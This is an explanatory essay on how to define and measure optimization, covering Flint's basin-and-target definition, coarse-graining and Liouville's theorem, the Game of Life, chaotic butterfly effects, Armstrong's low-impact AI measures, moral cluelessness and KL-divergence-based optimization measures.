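Flint argues that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. It tends towards maximum disorder, but nearly all possible states are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is almost as large as the basin. The commenter replied that this argument counts microscopic states. Counting large-scale states instead, such as patterns of temperature, gives one uniform pattern and an enormous number of uneven ones, which would make the universe an extremely powerful optimizer.

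Two descriptions of the same system can give very different measurements of optimization. Suppose 100 gas molecules start in the left half of a box and spread out until they reach a target of between 40 and 60 in each half. If a state is the number of molecules on the left, from 0 to 100, the target contains 21 of the 101 states, and reaching it is worth 2.27 bits. If a state specifies which molecules are on the left, the target contains about 96% of the 2<sup>100</sup> states, and reaching it is worth 0.05 bits.

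The commenter thought the large-scale count was almost always better, because people care about large-scale differences, and suggested adding some measure of how interesting the optimization is. *Defining optimization*, which lists difficult cases for definitions of this type, has a similar category of "boring optimization" for simple systems that just settle into an attractor. People are usually interested in optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive, but a bar of metal can be boring and still meet every condition in Flint's definition. Another commenter thought the definition depended mostly on whether the target set feels like a natural class to the observer.

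The definition requires a basin, which rules out many targets that somebody could invent after seeing the result. *Defining optimization* considers the claim that whatever happened was exactly what the system was optimizing for. On a billiard table, the exact final arrangement of the balls would be a poor target, because a slight push at the start would have produced a different one.

### Exact states never crowd together

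Flint insists that the states of a computer running gradient descent are physical arrangements of its atoms, so that the analysis covers the whole system and not just the number the computer works on. This would also limit the use of dummy variables, since adding variables to a description doesn't add atoms to the computer, but a complete physical description creates a different problem.

One reader objected that no closed physical system meets the definition. Entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a large-scale description, does not decrease in a closed system. The reader gave the example of a sealed box in which fungal spores grow into a mushroom. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, the mushroom should be one too. But the box with the mushroom has more possible microscopic arrangements than the box with the spores, so the system has moved to a larger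 set.

Liouville's theorem, a standard result in mechanics, makes the difficulty precise. An exact state of a mechanical system gives the position and momentum of every particle. If the system is closed, any set of exact states keeps the same volume as its states evolve by the laws of mechanics, though its shape may change completely.

Suppose every state in a basin of finite volume eventually enters the target set and stays there. The states fill the same volume after they arrive as they did before, and all of it lies inside the target. The target's volume therefore can't be smaller than the basin's, which contradicts Flint's definition.

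One rule with two variables halves x and doubles y at each step. If the states initially fill a square with sides of length 1, after seven steps they fill a strip 1/128 wide and 128 long, which still has an area of 1. Somebody who records only x sees every state move below 0.01 and can credit the system with 6.64 bits, as before, but somebody who also records y sees no reduction in area. Differences in x shrink while differences in y grow, so two states that start 0.001 apart in y are 0.128 apart after seven steps.

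Recording only x partitions the states into cells, one for each value of x. The contraction appears among these cells, not among the exact states. In real systems, a set of states can't stretch without limit in any direction, so it usually folds into ever thinner layers, which soon become too fine to follow.

The ball in the valley works in much the same way. It stops at the bottom because friction passes its energy to the molecules of the ground and the air. Without friction, it would roll back and forth forever. Once the ball has stopped, its position and speed no longer show where it started, but someone who knew the exact motions of all the molecules could in principle run the laws of motion backwards and find out which side it had rolled from.

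Flint considers the related problem that any sealed system eventually runs down. He suggests that the definition could be refined to assume that power comes in from outside, or to apply only up to a certain time. A time limit doesn't answer the objection about volume, because the volume is constant from the start. A connection to the outside can answer it, since the states of a refrigerator can contract while the kitchen absorbs the waste heat, but that description leaves out the kitchen.

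Flint's description of the tree is also incomplete in this sense, because it covers the arrangement of the atoms but not their velocities. The omission is reasonable, since people interested in trees don't need the velocities, and the tree does recover after losing a branch. But for systems that obey the laws of mechanics, a basin of attraction with a smaller target exists only relative to a coarse description, so anyone using the definition still has to choose one.

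### A world with known rules

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), by the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, applies Flint's ideas to Conway's Game of Life, a world in which every state and law is known. The game takes place on an infinite grid of squares, each alive or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Every other square is dead at the next step.

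A state of this world is a pattern, which specifies whether each square is alive. Krakovna and Kumar represent an agent as a pattern with finitely many live squares. They represent its surroundings, called a context, as another pattern. To combine the two, they cut a hole in the context and put the agent in it. By default the hole covers the agent's live squares and a border one square wide. The game then runs without outside interference.

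The context also includes the perturbations. To test a later disturbance, one puts its cause on the board at the start, such as a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) on course to hit the agent after a certain number of steps. An agent is robust for a target set within a set of contexts if the game reaches the target from every one of those contexts. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which the agent is robust, so the observer can't choose a narrower one the way Flint did with the bottle.

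Several of Flint's examples have counterparts in the game. Krakovna and Kumar compare the glider to a satellite, because it doesn't return to its old path after a collision redirects it. A block, which is a two-by-two square of live cells that stays unchanged, corresponds to the bottle cap. A pattern called an eater corresponds to the ball in the valley. It absorbs gliders that arrive along a suitable path and returns to its original shape, so only the eater remains on the board.

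The Game of Life also avoids the physical objection, because its rules destroy information. A board with one live square and a board with none both lead to an empty board, and the earlier board can't be recovered from the result. Liouville's theorem has no counterpart here, so many exact states can become one even when the description leaves out no variables. For example, after an eater absorbs a glider, no trace remains of the direction the glider came from.

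Even if we know the states completely, we still need a way to compare the sizes of two sets. Every pattern is trivially robust if the target is large enough. For example, the target could be the set of all boards that contain the pattern in the right place, and the game starts inside that set. The target therefore has to be small, but Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure its size. They list counting states as one option, but a single glider on the right path can start at any distance from the eater, so even this simple basin contains infinitely many states.

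Another suggestion is to measure a set by its complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that describes it. This would give a finite number for many infinite sets. However, the set of all possible boards has a very short description, so it would count as smaller than many sets that it contains. Complexity may be a reasonable measure of how simple a target is, but it can't also measure how broad a basin is.

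Krakovna and Kumar originally treated the empty board as an optimizing system because one or two live squares added to it die out at once. They withdrew the example after noticing that every finite pattern is robust in this way to a few live squares placed far enough away. In a four-by-four window on an otherwise empty board, there are 137 ways to have at most two live squares. All of them lead to the empty board in a single step, which gives a score of 7.1 bits if they are weighted equally. A ten-by-ten window allows 5,051 ways and gives 12.3 bits. Adding squares to the window raises the score, as adding the dummy variables does, although the squares are part of the world itself.

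One commenter proposed calling a set of states a "macrostate", as physicists do, and measuring its size by the logarithm of the number of states in it. The authors thought the term might fit well. But on an infinite board that number is often infinite, so someone would first have to decide how much of the board to count.

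## Does ignoring small details remove butterfly effects?

Grouping similar states together doesn't reliably remove butterfly effects. A wing flap drops out of the measurement if the cells are so large that it can't move the world from one to another, but in a chaotic system small differences grow. Even if the only two outcomes are "a storm strikes the coast on Friday" and "no storm strikes the coast on Friday", a flap some weeks earlier may determine which one occurs.

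In 1961, Edward Lorenz reran a weather program that had about a dozen variables, rounding one of them from .506127 to .506. The new forecast was dramatically different, as Campbell (2025) recounts in *National Geographic*. By rounding, Lorenz had treated two starting states as one, putting them in the same cell. This mattered because states that began in the same cell in his program didn't always end in the same cell.

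In his 1972 talk, Lorenz said that small errors in the large-scale weather pattern double in about three days. Small errors in finer details, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less, and after a day or so they cause noticeable errors in the large-scale pattern. He called this effect on the large-scale pattern less firmly established than the doubling times. If he is right about it, the positions of today's clouds still affect what an observer who records only the large-scale pattern will see next week.

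Ignoring details matters less in some systems. In his 2012 work on reduced impact, Armstrong imagined two gases in adjacent compartments of equal size, just before someone removes the wall between them. The average pressure helps predict what happens next, but knowing the two separate pressures adds nothing, because the differences even out.

### A rule that doubles

A rule that doubles a number is simple enough to follow digit by digit, and it pushes states apart instead of pulling them all together as the halving rule does.

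In the doubling map, the state is a number x from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). From 0.3, the state moves to 0.6, then 0.2 (doubling gives 1.2, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.2), then 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on.

Doubling a binary number shifts every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Dropping the whole-number part then deletes the digit that crossed the point. The first digit after the point is 0 if x is in the left half, below 0.5, and 1 if it is in the right half. The digits of the starting point therefore give the halves the state will visit, in order. For example, 0.3 begins 0.010011 in binary, so the state visits left, right, left, left, right, right. If the start counts as step 0, the twenty-first digit gives the half at step 20.

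Suppose a disturbance replaces every digit after the twentieth. This changes x by at most 2<sup>-20</sup>, or about a millionth. Through step 19, the state visits the same halves as before. From step 20 on, only the new digits determine where it goes. A disturbance a thousand times smaller would delay this by only ten steps.

The new digits can come from a butterfly or a planner. The butterfly's digits are random, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The planner wants the state to stay on the left for as long as possible, so the planner sets the first m new digits to 0 and leaves the rest random. The state then stays on the left from step 20 to step 19 + m. Random digits would achieve this with probability 1/2<sup>m</sup>, so it counts as m bits of optimization.

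The planner's disturbance is no larger than the butterfly's, but it has to be far more precise. Keeping the state on the left for ten steps requires getting the digits right through the thirtieth, and a thousand steps requires this through digit 1,020. If the planner can't overwrite x and can only add a small amount to it, it also has to know the existing digits that far. Engineers steer some real chaotic systems with small pushes, though they usually correct the course repeatedly.

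When the doubling map runs on a computer, rounding can be a third source of digits. A typical program stores 53 binary digits and fills the empty places with zeros as the stored digits shift left. After about 53 steps the state is exactly 0, and it stays on the left forever. An observer who took random digits as the default would attribute an enormous amount of optimization to the rounding, although nobody wanted the state on the left.

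### Three records of the same run

An observer who records the exact state sees a change at once, whoever supplied the digits. In Armstrong's example, the species of a plant in his garden affects the particles around it, and within eight minutes it changes the positions of atoms in the sun. If outcomes are exact states, the plant's species matters as much as who becomes the next American president.

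The second observer records only whether the state is on the left or the right at step 25. This partition has just two cells, but the butterfly's flap still moves the state from one to the other half the time. The twenty-sixth digit determines which side the state is on at step 25, and after the flap that digit is random, so it has an even chance of differing from the old one.

The flap doesn't change the probability of each cell, however. An observer who doesn't know the old digits gives the left half a one in two chance both before and after the flap. If a planner instead fixes at least six digits, that chance becomes 1. As with a single year's storm, one run isn't enough to distinguish the flap from the planner. They differ in their probabilities, which can be estimated only from repeated runs or a good model.

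A third observer measures the share of the thousand steps from step 20 to step 1,019 that the state spends on the left, and sorts it into five equal bins. With random digits, the state spends an average of 500 steps on the left, with a standard deviation of about 16. The chance that the share falls outside the middle bin, 40% to 60%, is below one in a billion. This is equally true before and after the flap, so this observer's record no longer shows the butterfly effect.

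The bins also hide the effect of ten steps of steering. These steps raise the average count from 500 to 505, but the chance of leaving the middle bin is still below one in a billion. Using the exact count instead of bins helps only a little. A count of 505 scores 1.37 bits, compared with 0.96 for a count of 500, so 10 bits of steering add only about 0.4 bits to the score.

| Observer's record | Random digits | Ten chosen digits | A thousand chosen digits |
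| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact state | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Half at step 25 | Changes half the time, but the chance of left stays at 1/2 | Left for certain | Left for certain |
| Share of 1,000 steps on the left, in five bins | Middle bin | Middle bin | Top bin |

Even a hundred steps of steering would usually go undetected. The count would average 550 and fall outside the middle bin in about four of every 10,000 runs. The middle bin and the bins above it hold practically all of the default probability, so a planner who preferred the left would normally score zero for steering worth 100 bits.

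A planner who chooses a thousand digits can put the state on the left at every step, an effect that is easy to see. The top bin covers every result in which the state is on the left for at least 80% of the steps, and random digits land there with a chance of about one in 2<sup>283</sup>. The planner's measured optimization power is therefore about 283 bits rather than a thousand, because the bin also contains many much less extreme results.

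### What averaging filters out

Measuring outcomes as long-run averages removes the effect of a butterfly's flap, but it also removes the effect of brief steering. Outcomes that specify a date keep both effects, and the observer then needs probabilities to tell them apart. Neither kind of outcome is better in general. An insurance company that covers a coast for fifty years may need only the average number of storms, while a town's residents may need to know whether a storm will hit on Friday.

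Lorenz thought that quantities such as weekly average temperature and weekly total rainfall might be predictable further ahead than whole weather patterns. But a week is a short period to average over, and a small disturbance could still change these quantities even if they are easier to predict.

The filtering also depends on dividing by the number of steps. If two runs of the doubling map have independent digits, as they do after a random flap, the numbers of steps they spend on the left differ by about 18 on average over a thousand steps, or 1.8% of the steps. Over a million steps, they differ by about 564, or less than 0.06%. If one person dies at each step on the left, a random disturbance has a growing effect on the number of deaths, even though its effect on the death rate shrinks toward zero.

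Averaging over time removes the flap's influence partly because almost every starting point of the doubling map has the same long-run share, one half. If the rule instead kept the state forever in whichever half it occupied at step 20, a random flap would switch the long-run share between nearly 0 and nearly 1 half the time. Similarly, the smallest push decides which valley a ball on a ridge ends up in. A system with more than one basin of attraction can preserve a butterfly's influence indefinitely, and averaging over time doesn't remove it.

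### Subtracting two estimates, or estimating one difference

Averaging over time therefore doesn't reliably remove the effect of a butterfly's flap, and it removes too much of the effect of steering. The other option is to keep the dated outcomes and compare probabilities. In 2012, Armstrong noticed two ways to do this that sound alike but give very different answers.

One way to measure an AI's impact is to estimate the probability of each cell in the world with the AI and in the world without it, then subtract. Another is to estimate directly how far apart the two worlds will be. Armstrong warned that chaos makes the direct estimate unreliable. Someone who suspects that switching on the AI will move a hurricane already knows the difference is large, even without knowing where the hurricane will go.

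In the invented example of a storm that strikes one of four districts, suppose a butterfly's flap is the only difference between the two worlds. Each district has a one in four chance of being struck with or without the flap, so subtracting the probabilities gives zero for every district. But if the flap completely reshuffles the weather, the storm strikes different districts in the two worlds three times out of four, so the direct estimate is 3/4.

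The direct estimate is also 3/4 for the machine that sends every storm to the uninhabited district, because without the machine the storm would have gone elsewhere three times out of four. Unlike with the butterfly, subtraction also gives a large result, because the machine raises the chance of a storm hitting the uninhabited district from 1/4 to 1 and lowers the chance for each of the others from 1/4 to 0.

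*Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller's philosophical paper about how far our actions change the future, turns such lists into one number, the probability shift. It is half the sum of the differences between each cell's two probabilities. The shift is 0 for the butterfly and (3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4)/2, or 3/4, for the machine. Subtracting the probabilities therefore distinguishes the butterfly from the machine, although direct estimation gives them the same score.

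The subtracted estimates can never be larger than the direct one, because differences in opposite directions cancel before we measure their size. When the flap changes whether a given district is hit, it brings the storm there half the time and takes it away the other half. Direct estimation adds up the changes regardless of direction.

A probability shift still depends on the partition, but merging cells can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. If we merge the uninhabited district with one neighbour and the other two districts with each other, the machine's shift falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If the shift is zero for the finest cells, it is zero for any grouping of them.

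### Who has to be ignorant

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used probabilities in this way to discount a chance effect. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The AI serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. They argue that the breakfast should count as low impact because many kinds of minor events could have swung the election. They therefore judge impact by what anyone could have predicted beforehand.

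The hurricane and the election cancel only if they are unpredictable, meaning that the observer gives the outcome the same probability with the disturbance as without it. If the AI knows that apricots put this voter in the mood for Alice and that the other votes are tied, the chance of Alice winning is 1 with apricots and 0 with biscuits. The measured impact then goes from zero to the maximum, although the voter, the fruit and the result are the same as before.

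In the doubling map, an observer who knows only the first 20 digits of x before and after the flap can't predict the flap's effect at step 25, but one who knows the first 26 digits of both numbers can predict it exactly. Each further digit extends the forecast by one step. For an observer who knows finitely many digits, there is therefore an early date at which the flap doesn't cancel and a later one at which it does, while for an observer who knows all the digits it never cancels.

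An observer can need to know a great deal about other events before the effects of a small detail stop cancelling out. In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, one reader suggested a model in which a hurricane forms if an odd number of small events happen. Suppose one of these events is a sneeze. With everything else fixed, the sneeze always decides whether the hurricane forms. Now suppose an observer can predict each of the other events with 99% confidence, and that the uncertainties are independent. If there are a hundred other events, the sneeze changes the observer's probability of a hurricane by about 13 percentage points. If there are a thousand, it changes that probability by less than two parts in a billion. If the observer regards even one of the other events as a fair coin flip, the sneeze doesn't change the probability.

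This suggests that the cancellation is robust for weather, which depends on a vast number of events. It is less robust for an election, a rumour or a scientific discovery, because the path from cause to effect can be short enough for a well-informed observer to follow. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's own limitations help here, since an AI that can't predict an outcome will give it similar probabilities in both cases. The drawback is that a better forecaster would find that it has more impact, even if it did exactly the same things.

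Their paper also contains a formula that brings the direct estimate back. They ask whether somebody looking at the world perhaps fifty years later could tell if the AI had been on. The real AI, with its limited abilities, is to estimate the gap between two probabilities that an ideal forecaster would assign. It may not know which way the ideal forecaster's probabilities would differ, but it can be confident that they would. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an ideal forecaster with all the data might always detect the AI. They suggest giving it a random sample of the data and finding the share it needs before the data become more than ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A machine that has rearranged the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample gives it away. (A larger share means less impact, so anyone who wanted to use the number as a penalty would have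 to reverse it.)

An observer's ignorance can also make the effects of deliberate steering cancel out. Suppose a machine sends every storm to the same district, but the observer doesn't know which one. The observer gives each district a one-in-four chance of being hit by the next storm, with or without the machine, so the probability shift is zero. The machine's aim is as unpredictable to this observer as the flap's effect. A record of ten storms would reveal the steering, because without the machine there is only a 1 in 262,144 chance that all ten would strike the same district. Whether deliberate steering cancels out can therefore depend on whether the partition describes one storm or ten.

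### Consequences nobody can foresee

Moral philosophers have argued about the same cancellation for different reasons. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and James Lenman objected in 2000 that we have hardly any idea what consequences our acts have.

In Lenman's main example, which Shiller quotes, a bandit called Richard destroys a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC, but spares a pregnant woman, Angie, on a whim. Lenman asks us to suppose that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Richard's mercy would then have led to the deaths of Hitler's victims. The effects grow much as they do in the weather, though nothing in the example is as sensitive to small changes. Each change in who exists in one generation leads, on average, to at least two changes in the next, at least four in the one after that, and so on.

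MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout from an ethics course, presents an argument against the theory that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. If the theory were true, almost nobody could tell whether they were acting rightly, because the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. We couldn't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in deciding to begin the Holocaust, since that decision changed who was born ever after. But we can plainly tell that he did, so according to this argument the theory must be false.

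Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes the consequences an act will actually have from the ones a person should expect. She rejects two arguments that the actual ones don't matter. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and everything that child does then counts among the effects. So distant effects need not die away like ripples on a pond, as some philosophers suggested. Greaves also points out that a sum of independent random steps tends to move away from zero as the number of steps grows, so the good and bad effects can't be expected to cancel out, as others hoped. With a million effects, each worth plus or minus one, the total is on average about 800 away from zero, which is far larger than a benefit of one to the old lady.

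The unforeseeable effects still have an expected total of zero, because for every story in which moving a hand to the left leads to a hurricane in Bangladesh, there is an equally plausible one in which keeping it still does. Greaves concludes that these effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, so the foreseeable benefit determines which act is better. This is Armstrong's distinction between the typical size of the difference between the two futures, which is huge, and the difference between their expected values, which is not.

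The handout adds that known reasons are just as strong even if larger unknown ones may exist, since a human life is worth no less when other lives are also at stake. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post named after Lenman's paper, likewise holds that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

Lenman replied that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf and that each cover has a single colour. The chance of red is one in two if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one in n if they are n separate colours. Greaves calls this the problem of multiple partitions, and many philosophers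 have abandoned the principle because of it.

Greaves thinks they give up too much. Medical statistics, for example, often starts from evenly spread probabilities, and few people refuse their doctor's advice for that reason. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concludes that we need the principle to reason about practical matters but can't defend it independently.

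For a wing flap, the observer only has to assume that a hurricane is as likely with the flap as without it. This is weaker than assuming that a hurricane and no hurricane are equally likely, because the chance could be 3% in both cases. Splitting "hurricane" into ten kinds doesn't affect this, provided that the flap doesn't change the chance of any kind. The symmetry is between the two acts, so the number of outcomes doesn't matter. That makes the cancellation considerably safer than the claim about the books, though it still needs a reason to think that the evidence supports the same chances for both acts.

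Shiller argues that the cancellation may not require ignorance. If some events are truly random, an act leaves open a huge number of possible futures instead of producing just one. Two large random samples from the same population look much alike, and Shiller thinks the sets of futures left open by two routine acts are similar for the same reason. There are about 10<sup>67</sup> ways to order a pack of cards. Shiller estimates that a future can have roughly 10<sup>31</sup> different levels of total value, so even one fair shuffle could provide about 10<sup>36</sup> futures for each level. Sparing Angie made Hitler's birth possible, but it may have barely changed the chance that someone like him would rise to power.

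To show how an early influence fades, Shiller imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the other coin is used for the next toss. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias a little under 51% of the time. Shiller puts the resulting probability shift below 0.01, but by his own definition, which compares one starting coin with the other, it is 0.017. The shift from an even chance is 0.008. The influence still fades as he describes, since each toss removes 4% of what remains.

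But the two coins were designed so that earlier influences fade. A third coin that always landed heads and was never replaced by another would preserve its influence forever, like the ball that has rolled into one valley. Shiller restricts the claim to routine acts, on the grounds that they rarely set off lasting trends. The argument also requires real chance, because in a deterministic world each act leads to one future, and only an observer's ignorance can make the probabilities equal.

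Greaves describes a different limit, which she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, we have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be better than those of another, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

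One response that Greaves explores is to use a set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support a single one. Suppose a large wind farm might attract storms according to one credible model and repel them according to another. The chance of a storm striking the nearby town is 25% without the wind farm and between 20% and 40% with it, depending on the model. The wind farm's effect on that chance then ranges from a decrease of five percentage points to an increase of fifteen. Reporting zero would treat the disagreement between models as if the wind farm, like a butterfly's wing flap, were equally likely to cause or prevent a storm.

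## Can a measure separate disturbance from steering?

Comparing probabilities with and without a system excludes the butterfly, but it doesn't distinguish a useful change from a useless one. The machine that sends every storm to the uninhabited district and a faulty machine that sends every storm to one crowded district both shift the probabilities by 3/4. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong suggested using his measures of impact in reverse, so that a large deviation from the status quo would count as a lot of optimization. Both machines would then get the same score. To tell them apart, a measure has to combine the change in probabilities with somebody's preferences.

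### What the measure should do

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for such a measure in 2023. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, they hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon did for information, which was a vague idea until he showed how to measure it in bits. Their next post, *Optimisation Measures*, lists the properties they wanted. The measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number of points. It should meet six formal requirements:

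- A small change in the probabilities or the points changes the score only slightly (continuity).
- Multiplying all the points by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to all the points leaves it unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher than one with lower expected utility.
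- An action that picks between two others by a coin flip scores the average of the two (convex-linearity, which also covers unequal odds).

They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be interesting and not weird.

The rules about multiplying and adding exist because a utility function's unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Some earlier ideas break these rules. One formula, adapted from a proposal by Alex Altair, divides the gain in expected utility by the default expected utility. With eight hotels worth 1 to 8 points, the default average is 4.5, so reaching the second-best hotel scores 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. If every hotel gets 100 extra points, the score falls to 0.02. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also examines John Wentworth's idea of converting utilities into probabilities so that each extra point makes an outcome twice as probable.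 An extra point of expected utility then counts as one bit, so doubling all the points doubles the bits.

One reader objected to tying the score to expected utility. For someone who only wants money, a menial job that pays more than an armed robbery would count as more optimization than getting away with the robbery, and the reader asked why it should. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that a measure of difficulty would be reasonable, but thought one might want to credit only useful optimization.

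### Six requirements that give back expected utility

The six formal requirements leave little freedom in choosing a measure. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is the probability-weighted average of the scores for single outcomes. These averages must rank actions in the same order as expected utility. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two sets of outcome scores whose averages rank all gambles in the same order can differ only in their unit and zero point. The scores for single outcomes are therefore the original utilities in a different unit, with zero at the default average.

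A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed two such measures and recommended giving up on bits altogether. The first counts how many standard deviations an action gains over the default. The second sets the default at 0 and the best possible result at 1. The second-best hotel scores 1.09 on the first scale and 0.71 on the second, while the sixth-best scores −0.65 and −0.43. Both measures are reasonable, but they only rescale the hotels' points.

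MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider this result moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that no interesting measure meets all six requirements. The unit can depend on the default distribution and the utility function in a complicated way, and a clever choice of unit might still be illuminating.

Continuity also needs an exception. If the points for every outcome are repeatedly halved, they approach zero, but a helpful action's score has to stay the same. The score has to be zero when every outcome is worth zero points, so it must jump there. No measure can meet every requirement on the list unless the list excludes utility functions that value all outcomes equally. Excluding them seems harmless, since they leave nothing to optimize.

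### Crediting only the disturbance that was needed

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up convex-linearity. It starts with disturbance, a measure of how far an action moves the probabilities from the default, regardless of anyone's preferences. The action's optimization is the least disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high, and any disturbance beyond that does not count as optimization.

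The proposal measures disturbance by KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence). If p(x) is the default probability of outcome x and q(x) is its new probability, then

disturbance = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is the average number of bits of evidence that one observation would provide against the new distribution if the default still held.

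An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score. The size of that score is the smallest disturbance to the action's distribution that would raise expected utility back to the default level.

In the example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, guaranteeing the middle outcome rules out the other two, so the formula gives infinite disturbance. But the action's optimization is only 0.14 bits, because that is the smallest divergence from the default that gives the same expected utility of 3. The probabilities that achieve it are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2, below the default of 2.33, so it scores −0.02 bits. Yudkowsky's measure ranked this gamble above guaranteeing the middle outcome.

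Without convex-linearity, we can score only distributions over outcomes. We can no longer assign bits to each storm in the uninhabited district and then average over storms. We have to know or estimate how probable each outcome is with the system present.

### A switch and ten irrelevant bits

Suppose a switch controls a lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off, and having it on is worth one point. There are also ten bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which don't affect the score. Together, the switch and the bits have 2,048 possible states.

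If somebody biases the switch so that the lamp is on with probability 0.9, the disturbance is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits. No smaller disturbance would make the lamp as likely to be on, so the optimization is also 0.74 bits.

If somebody biases each of the ten bits to 0.9 instead, the disturbance is ten times as large, or 7.4 bits, but the optimization is zero because the lamp's chances haven't changed. The disturbances add up because the bits are independent, and KL divergence is additive over independent variables, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. Biasing the lamp as well gives 8.1 bits of disturbance and 0.74 bits of optimization.

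The table gives disturbance first and optimization second, for three different records of the same events.

| Biased to 0.9 | Record of everything | Record of the switch only | Record of the ten bits only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The switch | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0, 0 |
| The ten bits | 7.4, 0 | 0, 0 | 7.4, 0 |
| Both | 8.1, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.74 | 7.4, 0 |

All the optimization is in the switch, so dropping the ten bits from the record removes only waste. An observer who had only Armstrong's reversed measure of impact would still prefer a record of the ten bits to a record of the switch, because the ten bits contain most of the disturbance.

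### What merging does to KL divergence

Coarse-graining, or merging outcomes into cells, cannot increase KL divergence. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës motivate by the idea that grouping observations shouldn't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between two distributions equals the divergence between the probabilities they assign to the cells, plus the average divergence within the cells, weighted by the cells' default probabilities. Merging outcomes discards the second part, which is never negative.

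Suppose the storm machine is slightly unreliable and sends 97% of storms to the uninhabited district and 1% to each of the other three, compared with 25% each by default. The divergence is 2.99 bits. If we merge the uninhabited district with one neighbour and the other two districts with each other, the divergence falls to 1.84 bits. The lost 1.16 bits came from the difference in how the machine changed the probabilities of the uninhabited district and its neighbour. If we instead merge the three inhabited districts, the divergence stays at 2.99 bits, because the machine reduced their probabilities by the same factor.

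*Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) explains that dividing the range of a continuous quantity into finitely many cells can lower the divergence between two distributions but never raise it, and that suitable partitions come arbitrarily close to the full value. Changing coordinates doesn't affect the divergence, provided the observer converts both distributions. In the halving example, the state x and its square root gave different numbers of bits because the observer assumed an even default on each scale, and those are two different defaults.

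The inequality also applies to later effects. Suppose a planner can set ten on-off switches that would otherwise be set at random, and the rest of the world responds to the switches in the same way whoever sets them. Any outcome the planner can guarantee must already have had at least a 1 in 1,024 chance, because the right settings could have come up at random. Ten switches could trigger an enormous event, but they can't select one result out of a million equally likely ones. Likewise, an insect that chose between two equally likely flaps could decide where a storm strikes and still contribute at most one bit of steering by Yudkowsky's measure. This limit depends on the default. If the insect would otherwise never have flapped, a guaranteed flap has infinite divergence from the default, and the inequality sets no limit.

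### Why equally good outcomes can share a cell

Garrabrant's quantity stays the same however outcomes are grouped, as long as the outcomes within each group are equally good. Yudkowsky's score with default probabilities has the same property, but the proof for Garrabrant's quantity has to cover every distribution that could have achieved the result.

Merging detailed outcomes into cells does not change a distribution's expected utility, because all the outcomes in a cell have the same value. By the data-processing inequality, merging also cannot increase the distribution's disturbance. A distribution that is good enough on the detailed outcomes is therefore still good enough on the cells, so the least disturbance among good-enough distributions is no larger on the cells than on the detailed outcomes.

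Now suppose we start with any good enough distribution over the cells and divide each cell's new probability among its outcomes in their default proportions. For example, if two equally good outcomes have default probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and their cell's new probability is 0.8, they get 0.6 and 0.2. Expected utility again stays the same. If a cell's default probability is P and its new one is Q, then every outcome in the cell has p(x)/q(x) = P/Q, so its outcomes together contribute P log₂(P/Q) to the disturbance, the same as the cell does. The least disturbance measured on the detailed outcomes is therefore no larger than the least disturbance measured on the cells, and the two must be equal.

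When an action lowers expected utility, the same proof works if one spreads the probability in the action's proportions instead of the default ones. (If a cell has no probability to serve as a guide, any way of spreading will do.)

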